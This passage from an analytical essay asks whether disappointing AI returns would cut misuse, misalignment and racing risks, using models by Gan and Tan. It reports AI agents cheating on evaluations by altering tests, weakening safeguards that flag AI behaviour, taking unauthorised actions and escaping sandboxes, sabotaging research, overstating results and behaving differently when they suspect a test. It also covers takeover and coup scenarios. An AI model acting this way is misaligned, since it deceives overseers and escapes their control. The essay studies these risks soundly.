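Cheaper chips would bring the date forward slightly. Suppose a crash puts so many second-hand chips on the market that the price of compute halves. The cost would then fall to the group's $2 million budget about five months earlier if the compute required falls sixfold a year, or about eight months earlier if it falls threefold. The effect on people who run existing models would be more immediate. If compute makes up nearly all of the $1,000 cost of an attack like those on Firefox, a hacker with $10,000 could produce about twenty instead of ten.

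### Dangerous models without customers

A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods.

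In July, Anthropic had been more open about less sensitive results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did not put anyone's data at risk.

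*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether they all did. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the research and build on it.

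A thief, a disloyal employee or a government might have been able to misuse these models even though no customer had bought them. The episode therefore shows that the second premise does not require a product. Money is still relevant, because investors paid for the models expecting later sales, and breaking encryption would apparently take a lot more compute. But a state that stole the methods could supply the compute itself.

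When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it planned to restrict access to some of the model's skills, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities at first. Such restrictions reduce a company's sales, so a developer that badly needs revenue has a reason to relax them.

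### Using AI to seize power

Misuse can also mean taking over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Anyone attempting this today needs soldiers, officials and many other people to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI could do these people's work, their cooperation would no longer be needed.

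Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The people who build AI could give it loyalties that would stay hidden as governments and armies adopted it. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

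Exclusive access doesn't require customers, since a company's leaders could use an internal model that they never sell. The other two routes require governments and armies to use AI widely, so slow adoption would make them harder. But none of the three requires the developer to make a profit. An army can adopt AI even if the developer loses money on the contract, and a ruler might pay for loyal systems whatever they cost.

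A fair objection is that a group with exclusive access to a model that gives excellent strategic advice would still have to get past people with guns, unless it could take control of automated weapons or persuade enough of those people to join it. Exclusive access is therefore most dangerous when the group already holds power, such as command of an army. This makes the argument more plausible for presidents and generals than for the founders of a technology company.

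A funding crash could increase this danger while reducing the danger from bioweapons. If most developers failed and one company or government bought their chips and hired their researchers, it might gain a long lead over everyone else. That would make exclusive access more likely, but it would also leave fewer places for a terrorist to find a capable model. Widely available open-weight models, by contrast, help small attackers but make it harder for any one group to have capabilities that nobody else can match.

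### Following a funding shortfall through

Anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability once the leading developers have reached that capability and the open-weight lag has passed. A financing crash would probably delay the leading developers, but it could lengthen or shorten the lag. The table uses invented dates for a capability that leading models would reach at the start of 2028 without a crash.

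| | Leading models reach it | Open-weight lag | Anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | January 2028 | 6 months | July 2028 |
| Crash, same lag | July 2029 | 6 months | January 2030 |
| Crash, fewer open releases | July 2029 | 18 months | January 2031 |
| Crash, followers catch up | July 2029 | 2 months | September 2029 |

If existing open-weight models already have the capability, none of these delays makes any difference.

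The lag would grow if companies stopped releasing their best models openly. There are signs of this even without a crash. Meta and Alibaba both became known for open-weight models, but Epoch AI's data from May 2026 list Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an online service. A company short of money has good reason to charge for its best work. But a company that cannot win customers from the leaders may release a model openly to attract users, and companies that rent out chips benefit when people have free models to run on them.

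The lag would shrink if the leaders slowed down more than their followers. Followers are behind partly because they have less compute, so they might slow down less in a crash that mainly hit the largest American developers. A government could also keep funding its country's open-weight developers for political reasons.

A shorter lag would be bad for defenders. AISI notes that while closed models are ahead, defenders with access to them can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get equally good models without safeguards. In the last row of the table, the capability becomes freely available more than a year later than without a crash, but defenders have only two months to prepare with better models, instead of six. The extra time before those two months helps defenders only if they use it, for instance to replace old cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems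 to the new cryptographic standards in the first half of 2027, but a hospital with an old computer system may take much longer.

The risk of misuse also depends on why returns are disappointing. If models are less capable than expected, attackers could do less with them, although the models would keep the abilities they already have. If profit margins are thin, attackers would get good models at low prices, like any other customer. Slow adoption might even help attackers, because a criminal gang can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a water company may spend a year deciding whether to buy the software that would protect it.

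## Testing the danger from a single misaligned system

Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm. A misaligned system could do harm that nobody wanted, and the argument that a single one could cause a catastrophe has four steps:

1. A developer trains a system capable enough to get past the people and institutions that would try to stop it.
2. The system's goals differ from those its developer intended.
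3. The developer's tests and monitoring miss the difference.
4. The system gains enough influence to do irreversible harm.

These steps condense most of Carlsmith's premises, but they leave out deployment, because people disagree about whether the danger requires it.

Training a system costs a lot, mostly because of the research behind it. Running a few copies afterward costs little by comparison.

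The system's goals may go wrong because training rewards what a developer can measure. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever a program passes a set of tests. The agent can earn the reward by fixing the program or by altering the tests. If nobody notices the altered tests, training makes the agent more likely to alter tests again. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of AISI's capability evaluations. Exploiting a loophole is far from seeking power, but it shows that models can learn behaviour their developers don't want.

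Developers try to catch such problems by auditing models before release, monitoring what they do and write, and investigating incidents. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on 25 expert interviews, concludes that these methods largely work on today's systems but depend on features of those systems that may not last. For example, current models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, but a future design might reason entirely in its internal calculations.

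A system that went undetected might copy itself to computers its developer does not control. It might also alter the training of the next model to give that model the same goals, which would not require contact with the outside world.

None of these steps requires a customer. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* judges that misalignment the company already knows about, or that appears only in some situations, is less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use of the models than through Anthropic's own use. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems. Customers matter to the argument mainly because investors expect them to repay the cost of training.

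### What a developer gains from a model it never sells

A model that speeds up research is valuable to its developer even if nobody else uses it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. By October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's list prices, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, although OpenAI's own costs are probably lower.

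OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Faster research does not pay for electricity, so a developer with no sales would still need a backer, but it could offer that backer faster progress instead of revenue.

OpenAI's November figures also show how often agents finish research tasks without human help. The estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

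Inventing a new method is harder for AI than completing a well-defined task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models could match a recent human invention they had never seen, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, came closer but did not fully solve the task.

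One invention is a small sample, but other tests have had similar results. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On an open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also finds that agents lack creativity and judgement, and warns that a shortage of compute could hold them back even if they had both.

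Current models therefore do not seem able to run a frontier research programme alone, but it may be hard to tell when one can. METR's tasks were too easy to find the upper limit of what Mythos 5 could do, and Kinniment and colleagues report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A developer might have a dangerous system for some time before discovering the danger through testing.

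The need for human help also acts as a safeguard, because a person who corrects an agent can see what it is doing. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. As agents finish more work alone, people see less of it. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed on October 20 that two coding agents doing the company's own work, rather than a customer's, had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

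OpenAI's leaders accept that this kind of research is risky. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, described growing dangers from faster AI progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

### Evidence of misaligned behaviour in 2026

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AI agents at several organisations took actions during tests that their operators had not intended, some of them outside the test environment. In AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate in ordinary use is likely to be much lower, because AISI had deliberately allowed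 internet access and ran the tests without the safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a much larger search, covering about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. It found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as severe. But the search first picked out the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude itself then reviewed. It could therefore have missed harmful behaviour that stayed inside the company, or anything that Claude failed to recognise. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

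The incidents are also hard to interpret. In all four, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, so it may have been mistaken about its situation rather than willing to harm anyone. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's abilities and test results, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing uncertainty after the recent incidents. The company kept that rating for its next two models. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic's risk assessments, tentatively agrees with the rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

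AISI has also tested whether models would sabotage AI research while working as research agents. Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, and its output was more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not seem to have either problem. AISI tested only a limited number of scenarios, and notes that the models may have known they were being tested.

Some of this behaviour may be getting rarer. In Anthropic's controlled tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone than earlier models to break out of its test environment, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

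But Mythos 5.2 also seems to react to being tested more often than its predecessors. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or worse because it thinks the consequences are not real.

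Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test cases, but suspects it is being tested in 43% of the cases and always behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in 5.3% of the remaining cases (0.03 / 0.57). The correction is modest here, but a model that recognised every test could score 0% however it behaved in real use.

The post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, saw so much test awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The post also says that Claude Mythos sometimes recognised tests and changed its behaviour without any trace in its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

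There is good evidence that models sometimes do what their developers don't want, and that tests can miss it. There is much less evidence that any current model has a lasting goal of gaining power, but this evidence cannot rule out such a goal either, because a model that has one and can tell it is being tested might behave the same as a model without one.

### Whether people have to hand over power

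The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case that wide deployment matters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what a system can do from its power to change the world. A model may be capable of running a power grid, but it can't switch one off without access to the controls. They think people can decide how much access to give a system, limit its permissions, monitor it and keep ways to shut it down.

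They also expect organisations to hand over important decisions slowly, after a system has proved reliable in less important work. An AI that interpreted its instructions absurdly would fail long before anybody put it in charge of a factory. If they are right, weak demand would make a catastrophe less likely, because fewer institutions would have given AI power that it could abuse.

One objection is that a deceptive system could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and during deployment. That work is harder to rely on because current models sometimes change their behaviour when they think somebody is testing them, and a good record in minor jobs is reassuring only if the system would behave the same way in major ones.

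Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think one sufficiently capable system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers cannot choose AI systems' goals precisely because they train the systems instead of designing them piece by piece. A superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at almost every mental task, could act without permission. Regardless of its developer's sales, it could earn or steal money online, exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and pay or deceive people to get physical work done.

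The disagreement is largely about how capable an AI would have to be to take power that nobody had given it. The four incidents at Anthropic show that models can already gain some access without authorisation. But people had connected those models to the internet by mistake, and gaining access to a few systems is far easier for an AI than resisting a government that is trying to switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about systems much more capable than any that exist, so today's tests cannot confirm or refute their view.

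Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends less on sales than it first appears, because an AI developer is also an institution that can hand over power to AI. Before a model has any customers, the developer may let agents write its code, run its experiments and maintain its monitoring software. An AI with that access could influence later models and their safeguards. To cause a catastrophe, it would still have to extend its influence beyond the company, which would probably be easier if banks, armies and utilities already relied on AI.

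Wide use can also make people safer by exposing faults. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one session out of 100,000. If a developer runs 5,000 internal sessions, it has about a 5% chance of seeing the fault at least once:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{5{,}000} \approx 4.9\%$$

Over a million sessions, somebody would almost certainly see a model's fault. A developer with few customers might therefore trust a faulty model for longer. Wide use helps less if the model misbehaves only when it predicts it won't be caught.

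### Sales, research compute and the capability threshold

Of the possible reasons for disappointing returns, only a capability shortfall could prevent this catastrophe outright. If AI stopped improving before any system could overcome human resistance, the argument would fail at its first step. But a model that disappoints customers can still be useful for AI research. A law firm may need someone to take responsibility for every answer the model gives, while an AI developer can use it to try a hundred ideas, measure the results and keep the best one.

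Models keep improving despite thin margins as long as somebody pays for the next one, so the argument is largely unaffected. Low prices might even encourage a developer to keep its best model to itself. If rivals can quickly copy whatever it sells, it may gain more from using the model for research than from selling access at cost.

Slow adoption means that fewer institutions have given AI power. This matters a lot if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but hardly at all if Yudkowsky and Soares are. Slow adoption can also raise or lower research compute, depending on the developer's contracts and backers. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what happens to the invented developer from the first section if half of its sales disappear.

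| | Before | Compute under fixed contracts, backers cover the loss | Compute rented as needed, backers give no extra money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Compute for training and experiments | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Staff and other costs | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Operating profit | −3.0 | −6.0 | −3.0 |

Under fixed contracts, the developer must pay for idle chips anyway, so it moves them to research. Research compute rises by 24%, but the annual loss doubles. If backers refuse to cover a larger loss and the developer can cancel its rentals, research compute falls by 36%. Weak sales could therefore speed up research for a year or two, until the cash runs out, and then slow it down.

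OpenAI's experience in August shows that compute can move easily between uses. After early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. The following week, Astra's share of the chips used for reinforcement learning research fell by 59.2%, but compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that when new controls block one use of compute, it will naturally go to another. Chips that lose their customers would probably go to other uses too, as long as somebody could pay to run them.

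A financing crash would probably delay AI from reaching the threshold but not prevent it, because it would be enough for one developer to continue. Companies that depend on investors would stop first, but Google could still fund the work from its older businesses, and a large state could fund it from taxes.

The level of ability a system would need to do great damage could change during the delay. If hospitals, banks and armies kept adopting existing models, that threshold would fall, because software would control more of the world. Better monitoring and more secure computers would raise it. AI would have less power to abuse after a crash with slow adoption than after one in which cheap models kept spreading.

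## Testing racing between developers

A misaligned system is more dangerous if its developer is in a hurry. A developer may shorten its tests, or train a stronger model before it understands the last one, because a rival might build a stronger one first. This argument requires at least two developers that expect to gain from being ahead and have the money to continue, but neither has to be profitable now.

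The invented developer from the first section loses $3.0 billion a year. If its leaders believe that finishing a new model six months sooner would raise their chance of dominating the market from 30% to 40%, and that dominance would be worth $200 billion, then hurrying is worth $20 billion to them (0.10 × $200 billion). This year's loss matters only if it leaves them unable to pay for the work. If they decide that dominance would be worth only $10 billion, hurrying is worth $1 billion, and a fairly small risk might deter them.

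Formal models of racing between developers go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A team has less reason to be careful the more it values finishing first. Recent models can be used to study what happens when finishing first becomes less valuable.

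### A model of three competing developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5% of its compute to safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and capability research, which makes its models stronger. The share for capability research is chosen once by each developer and stays the same for the whole period.

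A catastrophe caused by any developer's AI destroys the value of all the developers. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, *H*, which adds up the monthly risk over the whole period. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>, so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% probability. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for more months. With Gan's numbers, the extra learning lowers the hazard more than the extra months raise it.

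The model uses these quantities:

- *N* is the number of developers.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the proportion by which a payoff loses value if it arrives a month later.
- Π is the prize, the extra value that goes to whichever developer wins commercial leadership.
- *B* is the base value, what each developer is worth without the prize.
- π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, Π / (Π + *NB*).
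- κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e<sup>κ</sup>.
- *V* is the value of a month, the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if development takes one month longer.

Suppose one of *N* evenly matched developers does just enough extra research to finish a month earlier. Its AI accounts for one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so the total hazard rises by *V*/*N*. For small changes, this reduces the developer's expected payoff by the same percentage.

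In return, the developer gets its payoff a month sooner, which is worth *r*. Its chance of winning the prize also rises, by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². As a proportion of what the developer already expects to receive, this better chance is worth

$$\frac{\Pi \times \kappa (N-1)/N^2}{\Pi/N + B} = \frac{\kappa (N-1)\pi}{N}$$

The developer stops speeding up when the cost of saving another month equals the gain:

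$$\frac{V}{N} = r + \frac{\kappa (N-1)\pi}{N}, \quad \text{so } V = Nr + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. It is the reduction in hazard that would persuade a racing developer to accept one more month of delay. With three developers, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, it comes to

$$3 \times 0.25\% + 0.075 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.75\% + 7.5\% \approx 8.3\%$$

If one rule set the pace for all three developers, none could gain on the others, and together they would bear all of the hazard. They would then accept another month of delay whenever it reduced the hazard by more than 0.25%. When they race, that threshold is 33 times as high.

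In the baseline scenario, racing developers put half of their compute into capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of a catastrophe is 75%. All three numbers are inputs to the model. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, assumes the 50% research share, and sets κ to the value that makes developers choose it. The model can therefore show how a given race would change if the reward changed, but not whether developers are racing or how dangerous it would be if they were.

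With the baseline numbers, the prize matters a great deal. If speed didn't help a developer win it, takeoff would last 55 months and the probability of a catastrophe would be 12%. A common rule would lengthen takeoff to 69 months and reduce the probability to 6%.

The prize matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the full-speed probability to 25%, removing the contest for the prize closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule, instead of 91%. Below about 12%, developers would put more than half of their compute into capability research even with no prize to compete for, because each bears only a third of the danger it creates and wants its payoff early. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of 5–10%, though for less specific scenarios than a full-speed takeoff. Someone who agrees with those researchers has less reason to think a smaller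 prize would slow developers down.

### When the prize shrinks

Halving π reduces the hurdle from 8.25% to 4.5%. Developers then put about 8% of their compute into capability research, takeoff lasts about 29 months, and the probability of a catastrophe falls to 49%. Halving κ has the same effect, because π and κ affect the hurdle only through their product.

But halving the prize does not halve π, because π also depends on what developers are worth without the prize. The table gives the hurdle for several changes in value from Gan's baseline, where the prize is three times the base value.

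| | Prize | Base value of each developer | π | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 300 | 100 | 0.50 | 8.25% |
| Both halve | 150 | 50 | 0.50 | 8.25% |
| Only the prize halves | 150 | 100 | 0.33 | 5.75% |
| Only the prize falls, by two-thirds | 100 | 100 | 0.25 | 4.50% |
| Only the base value halves | 300 | 50 | 0.67 | 10.75% |

The race does not change if the prize and the base value fall in proportion. If both halve, for example, each developer has half as much to gain by winning and half as much to lose in a catastrophe. If only the base value falls, developers race harder, because a company whose existing business has collapsed has less to lose but could still win the full prize. At a hurdle of 10.75%, they would take all the compute they could for capability research, and the probability of a catastrophe would rise to about 81%.

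The effect of disappointing returns on racing therefore depends on what investors and developers lose faith in. A financing crash that halves the price of every AI company may leave π roughly unchanged, and it may raise *r* because nervous investors want higher returns. Gan sets *r* at 3% a year, which is low for such risky companies. At 12% a year, with all else equal, the hurdle would be 10.5%.

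Thin margins are more likely to slow a race. If customers switch to whichever model is newest or cheapest, the first developer to arrive gains less and its lead has less effect on who dominates later, so both π and κ would be lower. Fast copying also limits how far ahead anyone can get. If rivals always caught up within four months, the longest possible lead would multiply the leader's odds against each of them by only 1.35, compared with 2.5 for a one-year lead.

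Gan considers the extreme version of this, in which every developer publishes its discoveries immediately. Nobody can get ahead, and developers slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Real open releases would slow them less, because they come after a delay and leave some research private.

Slow adoption makes little difference in the model. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a three-year delay in the prize would reduce its present value by about 9% and lower the hurdle only from 8.25% to 7.9%. A capability shortfall would have a larger effect, because developers who no longer believed they could build such powerful AI would have no prize to race for.

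The model leaves out some effects of a downturn. Developers' payoffs don't include revenue from customers, so a developer loses nothing by moving chips from paying customers to research. In reality, strong sales are a reason to keep some chips serving customers, and falling sales would weaken that reason. Compute in the model also doubles every six months regardless of investor confidence, but a crash would probably slow that growth. Developers might then be just as eager to race but unable to go as fast.

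Gan also holds the amount of safety work constant, although a company in financial trouble might cut it. Gan assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, which simplifies the arithmetic but is hard to rely on.

### How many rivals a crash would leave

A crash could also change the number of developers. Gan's results for different numbers are below. Each developer keeps its own compute, and the total hazard at a given pace does not depend on how many there are.

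| Developers | Hurdle | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

When there are more developers, each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. If each additional developer also adds its own hazard, developers may do less capability research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's examples with one to five developers.

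On these figures, a crash that reduced three developers to two would do a lot of good. But the model doesn't include the survivors buying the failed company's chips and hiring its researchers, which they probably would. With 50% more compute, the two could finish sooner than they would with their original compute.

A developer in financial trouble may also continue with less money. Gan calculates what happens if one of the three developers voluntarily cuts its research, and the result is the same if it cuts because it cannot afford the chips. Losing four-fifths of its research compute is equivalent to reducing its research share from 50% to 10%. Its two rivals reduce their shares only slightly, to 46%, and the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. If all three had to make the same cut, the probability would fall to 52%. A general shortage of compute therefore reduces the danger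 much more than one company's financial trouble does.

It is hard to predict which of these a crash would bring. Some companies that depend on investors would probably fail or merge, but cheap second-hand chips and unemployed researchers would help new ones start, and followers might catch up with weakened leaders. Five companies in a close contest could race harder than three with one clearly ahead. A crash that left only one developer would end the race but also give that developer the exclusive access that makes an AI-enabled coup more likely.

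### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow the race

In Gan's model, developers are more careful when the catastrophe is more likely. In Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the cost of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy. Two states are about to deploy AGI, and whichever deploys first wins most of its value. If the AGI is misaligned, both suffer equally.

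Let *A* be the value of AGI, *s* the share of it that goes to the state that comes second, *q* the probability that the AGI is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each state, and *I* the cost of deployment. The two payoffs are

$$\text{First} = (1-s)qA - (1-q)D - I$$

$$\text{Second} = sqA - (1-q)D$$

Subtracting the second payoff from the first removes the term with *D*:

$$\text{First} - \text{Second} = (1-2s)qA - I$$

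For example, suppose that AGI is worth 100, the state in second place gets 10% of that value, the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, and deployment costs 10.

| | Catastrophe costs 1,000 | Catastrophe costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −465 | −965 |
| Come second | −495 | −995 |
| Advantage of going first | 30 | 30 |

Both states would be much better off if nobody deployed, but each still prefers to deploy first, even when the catastrophe is made twice as bad. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region".

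The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about restraint. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down makes the world safer, since its own AI is part of the danger. In Tan's, the rival will deploy anyway with the same chance of disaster, so waiting does not make disaster less likely. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not attack can expect to avoid the war, so it has more reason to hold back when the war would be more destructive.

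The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the rival will deploy. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the two sides decide whether to race. In that model, both sides can stably hold back if the expected harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan's result applies to a race that neither side thinks it can stop.

The size of the reward still matters in Tan's model. In the example, the advantage of going first disappears if the value of AGI falls from 100 to 25, or if the state in second place gets 40% of the value instead of 10%. Companies with thin margins might also have no advantage in going first, because followers would quickly share in whatever the leader achieved. Tan assumes that states would have one, because the first state to have AGI could dominate the other militarily.

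Even if AGI were worth nothing, developers would keep racing if each thought its own AGI was sufficiently safer than its rival's. Suppose each side thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance. Deploying first then gives a payoff of −510 (−0.5 × 1,000 − 10), while letting the rival go first gives −600 (−0.6 × 1,000). Going first is better by 90, and the advantage grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan thinks this is a real motive in the industry, and cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as leaders who have justified competing on the grounds that others would be less safe. If these leaders mean it, they would still have this reason to compete when returns were poor, although they might lose their funding.

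### People in a simulated race

These models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. Participants played in pairs, and each chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

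Each Unsafe choice increased the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum would make people play more safely, and that people's general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about equally often with maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

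The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with nearly double the odds in the two fullest models. People who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in one of those models (*p* = 0.048) and not in the other (*p* = 0.113).

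The researchers had not planned these analyses, so the results are better treated as hypotheses than as confirmed effects, despite the paper's title. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. The reward for winning was the same in every group, so the experiment cannot show whether people race less for a smaller prize.

If the patterns hold for companies, a downturn that hit developers unequally could make racing worse. A developer that lost its funding and fell behind might take fewer safety precautions to catch up, and its rivals might respond by doing the same.

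### Rivalry between states

A state that wants AI for its army or its intelligence services does not need a product that sells. Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how hard two states might race. Suppose that being first is worth so much to them that π is 0.9. The hurdle is then

$$2 \times 0.25\% + 0.075 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 7.25\%$$

This is close to the 8.3% for three companies and well above the 5.0% for two. Gan did not design the model for states, and nobody knows the right parameter values, but the example shows that two rivals with no interest in profit could race almost as hard as three companies with a strong interest in it.

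Political leaders may also want to win for prestige. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump increasingly regards American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A stock market crash would not obviously change that, and might even make him keener to protect the industry.

Still, both states have to pay for the race, and the proposal for an American Manhattan Project did not commit any money. Private investors now pay for most of the American side. If they stopped, the race between states would continue at a similar speed only if governments replaced much of that money. Which country gained would depend largely on which government did so first.

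### Agreements to slow down

According to The Conversation's *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, Anthropic, to slow down in September 2026, and his competitors Altman and Musk agreed.

Investors disliked the idea. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) reports that chip companies suffered most when markets opened after the weekend. Erik Kratz, an investment manager, said this was because they were the most exposed to slower improvement in AI. Five large technology companies were expected to make about $795 billion in capital investments in 2026, with much of it going to chipmakers.

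But the reaction was mild. The main index of chip shares was still up nearly 60% for the year, and the S&P 500 was only about 2% below its record. Another investment manager, Chuck Carlson, would not take the talk of a slowdown seriously until he saw cancelled orders. Kratz thought a credible safety framework could make long-term spending on AI easier to finance.

Carlson also pointed out that once OpenAI and Anthropic sold shares to the public, shareholders would demand continued growth. Expected profit can in this way encourage racing even while a company is losing money. Anthropic has since gone public, but its founders' voting power partly protects it from such demands. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports, although the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

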